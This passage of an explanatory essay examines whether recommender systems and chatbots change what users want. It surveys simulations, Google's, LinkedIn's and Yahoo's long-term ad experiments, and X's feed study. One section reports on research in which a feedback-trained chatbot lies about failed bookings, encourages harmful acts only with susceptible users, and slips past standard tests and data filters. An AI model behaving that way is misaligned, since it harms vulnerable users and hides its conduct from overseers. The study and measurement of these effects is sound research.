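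Small changes in loyalty add up. If a type's interest in the top article is 0.5, one visit raises its loyalty by 0.015, which makes it about 1.5% more likely to appear relative to any other type. 100 such visits make it about 4.5 times as likely. Types that appear often also get more chances to gain loyalty. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues measured changes in the mix of user types separately from changes in each type's interests. They compared the current mix with the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the mix hasn't changed and about 2.3 if only one of ten initially equally common types remains. For interests, they treated each type's ten interest levels as a vector and used cosine distance to measure how far its direction had changed. This distance is zero if the direction is the same and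 1 if it has turned 90 degrees.

The experiment included 20 simulation runs with population-based training and 20 without. Each run had 20 learners, and the two sets of runs had matching random starting conditions. Every ten steps, the population-based version copied the learners with the most accurate predictions, but it did not adjust any other settings.

Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, and they improved faster. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. At any given accuracy above 60%, it produced more of both kinds of change than ordinary training did, while below 60% it produced less. The researchers infer that only fairly accurate recommenders can exploit the incentive. The lower figures below 60% may also be because recommenders trained this way reached a given accuracy sooner, so users had less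 time to change.

The simulation draws exactly one user per step, so traffic never falls, no matter how many types disappear. Accuracy is an average over the users who still visit, like clicks per user in the video service example. Applying the fixed-cohort rule here would mean testing the recommender on the original mix of ten types. A recommender that had recently seen only one type might do much worse on that test.

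The researchers built both kinds of change into the simulation, so it can't show that real recommenders cause either, or how large the changes would be. They call the simulation an "extremely crude representation of reality". Users also changed under ordinary training, so hiding an incentive does not prevent the change. The experiment shows that a different training method can speed up these changes with the same users, rules and measure of success. This result held for other settings as long as the types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

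Rotating the recommenders between copies of the simulation didn't help. It mainly slowed learning without population-based training, and had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far users changed when that training was used. The copies begin with identical users who then change in different ways, so a recommender that has adapted to one set of users may be wrong for the next. In the two simple tests, by contrast, the researchers wanted the same behaviour in every copy.

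## How a learning system can come to change what users want

Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated users' interests to change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, claims that real social media changes what people want, and that click-maximising algorithms learn to do this because it increases clicks. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that zdgroff quotes, Russell writes that the best strategy is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" rather than simply show people items they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

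A commenter called reallyeli replied with a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows it to them, which makes them more radical and leads them to click on it even more. Both accounts predict the same feed and the same radicalised users. In Russell's account, the algorithm favours extreme content partly because that content changes people, whereas in reallyeli's it would favour the content anyway and the change is a by-product.

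zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones do. People are hard to change, so a recommendation's effect on someone's later behaviour is probably small compared with the click it earns today, and hard to detect among all the other reasons people click.

To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm two items. One is very likely to get a click. The other is less likely to get one but makes the people who do click more polarised. An algorithm that only shows people what they already click on will choose the first. Training would favour the second only if it rewarded the later effect.

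### Fewer clicks now, more clicks later

Suppose a news service can show a user a mild article or a partisan one on each of ten visits. The user always has a 40% chance of clicking a mild article. The chance for a partisan article starts at 20% and rises by 10 percentage points each time the service shows one, up to 70%.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 | Visits 6–10 | Expected clicks |
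|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always mild | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% each | 4.0 |
| Always partisan | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% each | 5.5 |

Over the first four visits, mild articles get more clicks (1.6 compared with 1.4). The totals are equal after the fifth visit, and partisan articles lead from then on. A system that maximises clicks over all ten visits will therefore show the partisan articles.

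Now suppose the user's chance of clicking on a partisan article starts at 45%. Any click-maximising system will show partisan articles from the start, whether or not it takes later visits into account. The user still ends up clicking on 70% of them, but this time the system's behaviour isn't evidence for Russell's explanation.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses this distinction to define "user tampering". A system is exploiting user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected users' preferences. In the example, without this effect, the chance of a click on a partisan article would stay at its starting value. A system that maximises clicks over ten visits would then switch to mild articles if the starting chance was 20%, but not if it was 45%. Only the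 20% case therefore counts as tampering, even though the partisan articles change the user in both cases.

Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by switching the effect off. Nobody can switch it off in real people.

### What creates the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans base their analysis on the rule that a system has an incentive to bring something about if it can do so and doing so increases its expected reward. A recommender therefore has an incentive to change users only if its recommendations affect their interests, the changed interests lead to more clicks, and training credits the earlier recommendations with those clicks. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that even then, the system may not learn to act on the incentive.

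A system can learn that certain recommendations lead to more clicks later without having any variable that stands for what users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics, because her interest affects her clicks even though it doesn't appear in the data.

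The way a company trains its system determines whether later clicks count:

- **One-step prediction** counts only the click on the item being shown. In the example where partisan articles start at 20%, such a system shows mild ones.
- **Repeated retraining** fits a new one-step model to recent data every so often. If the service shows enough partisan articles in random tests, the user's chance of clicking on them passes 40%, and the next model switches to them. The model gets no credit for having changed the user, but it takes advantage of the change.
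- **Reinforcement learning** chooses actions by the total reward they lead to over time, so it can credit today's article with clicks on later visits.

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to rewards further in the future. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the clicks on successive visits, the system maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the current visit counts. If the user in the example keeps visiting indefinitely, γ = 0.5 gives mild articles a value of 0.80 and partisan ones 0.59. With γ = 0.9, the values are 4.0 and 5.7. The same learning method thus makes opposite choices depending on one setting.

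Retraining can also reward later results if the company keeps the version of its model with the best long-run engagement. Population-based training had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Kasirzadeh and Evans report that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations. A commenter in zdgroff's discussion pointed to a paper on Facebook's use of it for notifications, but couldn't tell whether a method that optimized only one step ahead would have done as well. A platform that uses reinforcement learning has an incentive to change its users only if the method counts rewards over a long enough period for the change to increase the total reward.

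### Shifts without planning

A system that never looks ahead can still change people. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one user whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 (against) and 1 (in favour). Each news item she receives is either in favour (1) or against (−1), and afterwards:

new opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × position of the item

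Here α, β and γ are weights that add up to 1, so γ is no longer a discount factor. She clicks with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position. If her opinion is 0.3, she clicks on 65% of items in favour and 35% of items against.

The recommender tracks the share of each side's items that she has clicked on. It recommends the side with the higher share 95% of the time and the other side 5% of the time. It does not try to predict how she will change.

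Suppose her initial opinion is 0.3 and the weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, values that Rossi and colleagues use in some of their simulations. Their formulas give these long-run averages:

| News she receives | Opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 50% |
| 95% in favour | 0.60 | 77% |
| 95% against | −0.30 | 63.5% |

If her opinion had stayed at 0.3, a feed that was 95% in favour would have had a click rate of 63.5%. Half of the 27-point gain over random news therefore comes from matching her existing opinion, and half from the shift in it. A company that saw only the click rate couldn't tell how much of the gain came from each.

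The recommender can also settle on the side a user initially disagreed with. If a few chance clicks early on favour that side, the recommender shows her more items from it, and she may come to agree with it before further clicks correct the record.

More randomness weakens both effects. If the recommender shows the less successful side 25% of the time, a user whose feed mostly favours the issue ends up with an opinion of 0.40 and a click rate of 60%. Rossi and colleagues conclude that a service has to accept fewer clicks to reduce its influence on opinion.

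In this model, every headline affects the user's opinion, even one she doesn't click, so a one-sided feed is bound to shift what she thinks. A single number represents both what she believes and what she likes to read. The model supports reallyeli's point that a shift in opinion doesn't show that a system had any incentive to cause it, but it can't show how much real readers' opinions would shift.

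Ignoring changes in users can also defeat an attempt to protect them. In Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a service never recommends harmful items, but users who turn down its recommendations may find such items elsewhere:

chance of harm = chance of turning down the recommendations × harmful share of what the user picks elsewhere

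If a user's preferences are fixed, recommendations can influence only whether the user rejects them. The list that gets the most clicks then also does the least harm. Chee and colleagues prove that this list remains optimal when the system's goal includes a penalty for harm, however large.

For example, suppose users accept list A 80% of the time and list B 70% of the time. When they reject a list, they pick something elsewhere, and 5% of those picks are harmful. The chance of harm is then 1% with A and 1.5% with B. But if months of seeing list A change users' interests so that 20% of their picks elsewhere are harmful, the chance of harm with A rises to 4%. A system that treats preferences as fixed would still choose A.

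### A recommender that gives up early clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether reinforcement learning would give up clicks to change simulated users' preferences. Their recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users are strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right or strong right. A strong left user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one.

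Seeing articles from the opposing side makes these users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is loosely based on studies of social media users.

The rule can make it worthwhile to recommend articles that few users will click on. Showing 30 left-wing articles to a strong-left user whose preferences stay the same would get 12 clicks on average. If, for illustration, ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75%, those ten would get one click and the remaining 20 left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16.

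The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. It learned to first identify which side a user was on. It then recommended mostly articles the user was unlikely to click on, which polarised the user, and afterwards recommended articles that matched the user's new views. It did this with every type of user except the centrist.

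This is the behaviour that reallyeli's test is meant to detect, because immediate clicks can't explain the low-click articles. But the researchers had built in an effect strong enough to exploit, and gave the recommender only three sources and five types of user to learn about. A simulation of this kind can show that a training method finds an opportunity to change users when there is one, but not that real users present such an opportunity, or that a real system could detect it among thousands of other influences on what people click.

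Kasirzadeh and Evans also consider a remedy in which a company could estimate a user's preferences at the outset and reward the system for the engagement those preferences predict, instead of for actual clicks. The system would then get no extra reward for changing the user. However, if a user became interested in politics independently, the system would still recommend little political content. A better remedy would have to distinguish changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

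### Estimating and penalising a shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague propose that a company predict how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. They also propose training the recommender to avoid changes that look suspicious.

The test used simulated users because checking the estimates required knowing users' true preferences. Each user's preference is a direction, expressed as an angle, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to their own. They see a list of items and choose one, usually one they value highly. All users start with preferences near 130°.

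Two features of the simulation give a recommender an incentive to change users. Users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. Users with preferences near certain angles also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. This resembles Russell's scenario, in which a more predictable user is worth more. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the experiment so that reinforcement learning would act on this incentive.

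A real company would see only the lists it showed and the items people chose, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 such records, each ten steps long. The network estimates a user's current preferences, and a fixed formula converts them into the chance that the user will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the users' actual choices.

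A simulation predicts the effect of a new recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender produces a list, and the simulation draws a choice, adds it to the user's history and repeats the process. On records it hadn't seen in training, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that used the true rules for how those preferences changed. This held even when the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate formula for how users choose.

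To penalise suspicious changes, the researchers needed standards of comparison. One was the user's initial preferences. Another was the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which they call "natural" shifts. They then trained recommenders to maximise a total of three scores:

total = value of the chosen items under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under "natural" preferences

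A recommender that changes users until they like whatever it offers scores high on the first term but may do badly on the others. The table shows the average scores for recommenders trained and judged using the users' true rules.

| Value of the chosen items under | One-step, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | One-step, with penalty | Reinforcement learning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
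| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Total** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **12.90** | **16.05** |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items they would have found almost worthless at the start. It moved most users' preferences into one narrow region. The one-step recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

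The penalty largely prevented the shift. It also reduced engagement under reinforcement learning by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company might not accept it. The researchers judged the recommender on the same total they had trained it to maximise, so the total of 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, and the separate scores are more informative.

The researchers also trained recommenders on the neural network's simulated users, as a company would have to do. The penalised recommender again did much better than the unpenalised one, with true totals of 15.52 and 3.36. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised recommender at more than twice its true total. A company that relied on such a network might recognise the better recommender and still think the worse one acceptable.

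Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for what is natural. Someone who develops a lasting love of opera because of a good recommendation has moved away from both standards, so the method would penalise the recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a user's choices at the moment, so even a passing mood would count as one.

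### More clicks on fewer favourites

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares what users click on with what they liked at the start, rather than with how they would have changed anyway. Before making any recommendations, its simulation shows each user every item separately, so that other items on the page can't influence the result, and records the chance of a click. The items with the highest chances are the user's initial favourites.

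Their Manipulation Score rises when a list gets more clicks than one ranked by initial preference, and when a smaller share of the clicks go to favourites. It is 1 if neither happens. Suppose a list raises the click rate from 20% to 25% and lowers the favourites' share of clicks from 80% to 60%. The score adds each change divided by the sum of its two values, and takes the exponential:

exp[(0.80 − 0.60)/(0.80 + 0.60) + (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.25 + 0.20)] ≈ 1.29

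The other measure, Preference Shift, compares a user's ranked list of favourites before and after a series of recommendations. It is 0 if the list hasn't changed and 1 if the two lists have nothing in common.

One experiment used simulated users based on real search data. When the system ranked items by users' initial preferences, users clicked on 19.6% of them, and 84% of the clicks went to favourites. Choosing the order that got the most clicks raised the click rate to 23.2% but lowered the favourites' share to 55%. Multiplying the averages suggests that clicks on favourites fell from about 16 to 13 per 100 items shown, while clicks on other items rose.

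This experiment shows that a rising click rate can mean a poorer match with users' initial preferences, but it does not show that those preferences changed. The order of the list could explain the result without any such change. An item may look better next to a worse alternative, and the same user might return to her old favourite on a different page.

Zhu and colleagues looked for changes over time in another simulation, where users received up to 20 recommendations in sequence. Items belonged to ten topics and varied in quality. Each item took some of the user's limited time, but better items took less, so users who saw them stayed longer. A planner chose items by expected total clicks over the remaining rounds. The researchers compared it with a system that always followed users' initial interests and with two neural networks trained on a mixture of records from the planner and that system.

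| | Click rate | Favourites' share of clicks | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial interests | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
| Network without recent history | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
| Network with recent history | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |

The planner got fewer clicks in the first nine rounds than the system that followed users' initial interests, but more from the tenth round on. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the planner actively changing users' preferences. However, part of the gain came from users staying longer because the planner showed them better items, since users who had left counted as zero clicks. It is also debatable whether steering people towards better items on topics they hadn't initially preferred is manipulation.

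The network with recent history came close to the planner's results. Half of its training data came from the planner, which may explain how it learned to make similar recommendations. A company that replaces a planning system with a simpler one may therefore preserve some of the old system's influence on users if the new system learns from the old one's records.

More clicks didn't always go with a smaller share for favourites, since one model in the search experiment had both fewer clicks and a lower favourites' share than another. The measured shift also needs to be compared with a baseline. In a simulation based on data from a games company, reinforcement learning produced a Preference Shift of 0.77, but the baseline of recommending users' initial favourites produced 0.65, so most of the shift occurred without any attempt to maximise clicks. Zhu and colleagues write that this simulation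 shows "real users can be manipulated", but the users were models fitted to past behaviour. Such models may be unreliable when a new system shows people things the old one never did.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot can adapt every sentence to the person it is talking to, whereas a recommender can only choose among existing items. Companies also have reasons to train chatbots on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users.

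The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users, then trained it to produce more responses like those that got high ratings and fewer like those that got low ones. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

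The four kinds of conversation in the study bear on Russell's claim in different ways. In conversations resembling therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful and rated encouragement highly. In political conversations, they rewarded agreement. In both, the chatbot gained approval by endorsing what users already wanted or believed, as in reallyeli's explanation. The chatbot also learned to hide failed bookings, which changed what users believed but not what they wanted.

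The fourth kind is closer to Russell's scenario. Users were unsure whether to do something risky, and the chatbot learned to make them more likely to go ahead. In the simulation, those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for earlier advice that had changed what users did. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. The change also involved only one decision and might not last beyond the conversation.

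Most real people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mix of users, most of whom rated only appropriate responses highly. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved harmfully only with them. This also happened when nothing in the conversation described them as gullible.

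Average results can easily miss behaviour that affects only a few susceptible users. If 200 of a service's 10,000 users are susceptible, a random check of 100 users' conversations will include about two of them. Standard tests may miss the behaviour entirely, because their questions lack the cues that set it off. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

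The researchers tried to prevent the problem by mixing safety-training examples into the data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the harmful behaviour, although they improved scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

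These results came from training that looked only one or two exchanges ahead. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They expect better long-term training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't settle this. The study had no real users, so they also couldn't measure how many people would reward a chatbot for harmful responses, or whether its influence would last.

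## Testing whether users' preferences have changed

Simulated users change however researchers program them to, so only experiments on real people can show whether a system changes what people want. Comparing users with an ordinary holdout group isn't enough. If a music service promotes jazz and its listeners play more of it than the holdout group does, they may do so only because jazz is at the top of the page, and they may go back to pop once it is moved.

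In the forum discussion of Russell's claim, zdgroff proposed a two-stage experiment, which can be called a common-system test. The researcher first exposes one group to a recommender and keeps another group away from it, then puts both in the same environment and checks whether they behave differently. If they do, the cause must have occurred earlier, because both groups now face the same system.

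### Separating the page from its lasting effects

Suppose the music service randomly chooses 10,000 listeners to get a page full of jazz for three months, while another 10,000 get the usual page. Near the end of the three months, it shows the jazz page for one day to a random sample of other listeners who have only had the usual page. Afterwards, everyone gets the usual page. The table gives daily jazz plays per 100 listeners.

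| Page they see that day | After three months of the usual page | After three months of the jazz page |
|---|---|---|
| Usual page | 20 | 26 |
| Jazz page | 50 | 60 |

During the three months, an ordinary holdout would show a difference of 40 tracks (60 − 20). The one-day sample makes it possible to divide this into two parts:

difference during exposure = immediate effect of the page + learned effect of past exposure

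60 − 20 = (50 − 20) + (60 − 50)

Most of the difference, 30 tracks, appears on the first day and comes from the page itself. The other 10 come from the three months of exposure. When everyone returns to the usual page, the difference is 6 tracks. This can differ from 10 because the usual page offers less jazz and some of the learned effect may already have faded. As in any holdout, the service has to keep counting the people who left.

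Giving everyone "the same system" is difficult if the usual page is personalised. One group's records will contain three months of jazz, so the recommender will offer that group more of it. The 6 extra tracks may then reflect those records instead of the listeners' tastes. Some listeners may also have followed jazz musicians, whose new releases keep appearing. To rule out both effects, the service would have to offer everyone an identical list of tracks for the test and ignore their history and settings.

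If the difference remains even then, listeners may have learned which jazz musicians they like, or they may play jazz out of habit. zdgroff acknowledged that the proposed experiment doesn't address information. The service could play the same samples to both groups before they choose, which would narrow the gap in knowledge but not close it. To test for habit, it could move the jazz button or ask people to pick music for the next hour from a plain list. Either change should weaken a habit that depends on the old layout, but not a taste for jazz. Repeating the test some months later would show whether the change lasts.

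reallyeli, who had offered the simpler explanation for radicalised users, objected that an experiment like zdgroff's wouldn't prove anything about what the algorithm was trying to do. That is correct, since the experiment measures a change in users and not the reason for the recommendations. To investigate the reason, a company could look at what the training rewards. It could also randomly assign real users to two versions of the recommender, only one of which gets credit for clicks on later visits. If both versions recommend the same things, any change in users is a by-product.

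### When the holdout starts too late

Someone whose preference has already changed looks like a sure thing in a later experiment. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people would buy a brand of running shoe each month without any advertising. A year of ads gives another 200 a lasting preference for the brand, so they now buy it whether or not they see this month's ad. This month's ad persuades 10 more.

| Group | Ads last year | Ads this month | Buyers per 1,000 people |
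|---|---|---|---|
| Regular audience | Yes | Yes | 310 |
| Holdout chosen this month | Yes | No | 300 |
| Holdout chosen before the first ad | No | No | 100 |

The earlier holdout shows that the advertising produced 210 of the 310 buyers, many of whom became loyal because of it. If the company judged only by the holdout chosen this month, it would conclude that the ads add 10 buyers, that 97% of buyers would have bought anyway, and that it is wasting money on loyal customers.

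Both holdouts are properly randomised, but they measure different effects. The late one correctly measures what this month's ads add, which the company needs to know when deciding whether to keep buying them. It can't measure the effect of earlier ads, because both of its groups saw them. If people gradually lose their taste for the brand without ads, purchases in the late holdout will fall below 300, and that decline will show part of the earlier effect. If purchases stay at 300, either the ads created loyal customers or those customers were loyal all along.

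To tell these apart, a company has to choose the holdout before exposure begins, for instance by assigning each new user at random on joining, and then keep that group unexposed for a long time. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* (Collis) describes an ideal experiment that switches ads on and off at random over a long period, since users can take a while to adjust. Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of tests a day, exclude a holdout group from all of them to measure the tests' cumulative effect.

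### How Google measured changes in ad clicking

Google has used a common-system test to find out how the ads people see affect their willingness to click on ads later. Its researchers call a decline in that willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "sightedness".

When an ordinary A/B test runs for several months, the difference between the groups can change because users have learned to behave differently, or because the immediate effect of the treatment varies with the season or with other updates to the system. For example, if a new ad layout raises clicks by 10% in June and 12% in September, users may have learned to click more, or advertisers may have better offers in September. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found it basically impossible to correct statistically for variation in the immediate effects, because the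 learned effects were often much smaller, so they changed the design of the experiment instead.

Their simplest design has three stages:

1. Both groups get the existing system, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets the new system while the other keeps the existing one, typically for about three months.
3. Both groups get the existing system again. Any difference in clicking now comes from what they saw in the second stage.

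With this design, the company learns nothing about lasting effects until the third stage. To follow those effects as they develop, the researchers also drew a new random set of browsers each day from a large pool that otherwise got the existing system, and gave that set the new system for the day. They compared it with the browsers that had been getting the new system all along. Both groups saw the same kind of results page on the same day, so the season and other updates affected them equally. This comparison gives the bottom row of the jazz table for each day.

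Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Curves of this form fitted reasonably well:

learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

The same learning rate k worked for all ten. For example, if k meant that half the change took place in the first 30 days, a 90-day experiment would capture seven-eighths of it.

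Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, concluded that users' willingness to click on ads changed because of the relevance of the ads they had seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those ads led to. People became more willing to click after encountering good ads and less willing after poor ones.

This is strong evidence that exposure changes later behaviour, but not that it changes what people want to buy. A user who has stopped looking at ads may want running shoes as much as before. Most likely, users learn what to expect from a Google ad, and perhaps form a habit of skipping the top of the page.

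The experiments followed browser cookies, so people who deleted theirs dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that their results merely reflected peculiarities of long-lived cookies, because that wouldn't explain why ad quality predicted the results so reliably. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects. All three researchers worked on search ads at Google, but their findings led the company to show fewer ads, which one wouldn't expect an ad team to favour. Over two years, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

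Google also built the measured effect into its ad auction, beginning with a change to the ranking formula in 2011. Internal slides from Google (2023), which the US Justice Department published as a court exhibit, give the formula in outline:

long-term value = bid × predicted click-through rate − "blindness" cost

Say one advertiser bids $2 a click for an ad with a 5% chance of a click, so each showing is worth 10 cents. Another bids $1 a click for an ad with an 8% chance, so each showing is worth 8 cents. If each showing also makes people less likely to click on ads in future, at an estimated cost of 4 cents for the first ad and 1 cent for the second, the second ad wins because it is worth 7 cents after that cost and the first is worth 6.

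The slides describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which drastically reduced the number of ads by raising the minimum score an ad needed. Revenue per thousand searches or page views fell sharply at first and recovered after several weeks. Total revenue took several months to recover. People also seem to have learned to search about 0.4% more.

Google's auction therefore accounts for how today's ads will change users' later behaviour, as Russell supposed click-maximising systems do. But engineers measured this effect in experiments and added it to the formula; an algorithm did not discover it while maximising clicks. In the case the slides describe, aiming for long-term revenue also favoured showing fewer ads.

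### Smaller effects at LinkedIn, and people who leave

LinkedIn adapted Google's design to the ads in its news feed. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied the minimum gap between two ads from three to nine posts, with six as the norm. Each gap had a group of about a million members who got it throughout the experiment on LinkedIn's mobile app. A pool of about 50 million members usually got the normal gap but had a 0.42% chance of getting a different one. Because LinkedIn members log in, the researchers could follow people instead of cookies. They calculated:

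learned change in click-through rate = (rate in the fixed group − rate in the pool) / rate in the pool

Both rates come from feeds with the same gap. If members who always got crowded feeds clicked on 1.9% of the ads, and members who only occasionally got one clicked on 2.0%, the learned change would be −5%.

After about three months, members who saw many ads in their feeds had become less likely to click on an ad, and members who saw few had become more likely to. These learned changes were much smaller than the immediate effects of the number of ads. Most were still growing when the researchers reported their results, so three months was too short to establish their final size.

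People who used LinkedIn every day adjusted quickly and then changed little, while members who had not visited in the past month adjusted gradually. Crowded feeds also reduced likes and other interactions with ordinary posts. The total number of these interactions showed no further learned change, but the number of different people interacting did change over time. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the less active members, who contribute little to the total. A click-through rate counts only people who still see ads, so part of the learned change may come from a different mix of people looking at the feed.

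The main lasting effect can also be that users leave. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* analyses three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, involving 10 million people. It reports that people who had seen intrusive ads made up to 6% fewer visits, searches and clicks, and that the reduction continued over sixty days. People had learned to avoid Yahoo or come to dislike it, but their taste in anything Yahoo might show them could have stayed the same.

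More activity during a test can be a sign of a worse service. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first, presumably because they need more attempts to find what they want, but in the long run more of them stop using it.

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring learning and departures together. The method suits services where people enter a test on different days. To find the effect of five days' exposure, the analyst can compare people who entered on day 1 with those who enter on day 6, then day 2 entrants with day 7 entrants, and so on. Each comparison estimates the same effect, and the method gives more weight to the more precise estimates. If one estimate has a variance of 1 and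 an independent one has a variance of 4, they get weights of 80% and 20%, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8.

In simulations, this method produced confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method, but the simulations assigned entry dates at random. In a live test, people who first turn up on day 6 probably use the service less than those who were there on day 1, and an analyst could mistake that difference for learning. Making the same comparison within a control group would show how large the difference is.

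Simionato and colleagues also simulated a streaming service that puts ads between streams. They took two weeks of real clicks from 41,768 users and added two artificial effects, a temporary rise in ad clicks and a growing number of departures. On average, a one-week test showed a gain of 0.32 clicks. The estimated long-run effect on users who stayed was close to zero, at 0.02. But the total number of clicks expected over a user's remaining time on the service fell by 0.70. A company that looked only at the first two measures would have kept the ads. The researchers chose how many users would leave, so the result shows only that these measures can lead to different conclusions.

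### Asking people what they like

Clicks are an indirect sign of what people want, so researchers sometimes ask people directly. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three controlled laboratory experiments, two of which used television programmes, on how a recommender's predictions affect people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues cite it as evidence that what a system displays can affect preferences.

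The study describes the influence as anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have just seen. Suppose a viewer would normally give a programme three stars. The service predicts that she will give it four and a half, and after watching she gives it four. She may have enjoyed the programme more because she expected to. Or she may have enjoyed it no more than she would have without the prediction, but was unsure how many stars to give and started from the predicted rating.

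The experiments measured preferences at the time of viewing, so they don't establish a lasting change. A common-system test would bring the same people back a month later, show them no predictions and let them choose between another episode and something else. The experiments also don't show that a system would learn to inflate its predictions, since the researchers controlled what people saw. They do give a reason to distrust ratings as a check on a recommender. If the service records the viewer's four-star rating, the prediction will look more accurate than it was.

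### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence recommenders have on preferences in practice. A large field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, has since measured how the platform's feed affects political opinions.

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, left some out and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned them to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked independently of X and paid participants to stay on the assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed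 the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives results for everyone assigned, whether or not they complied.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched |
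|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

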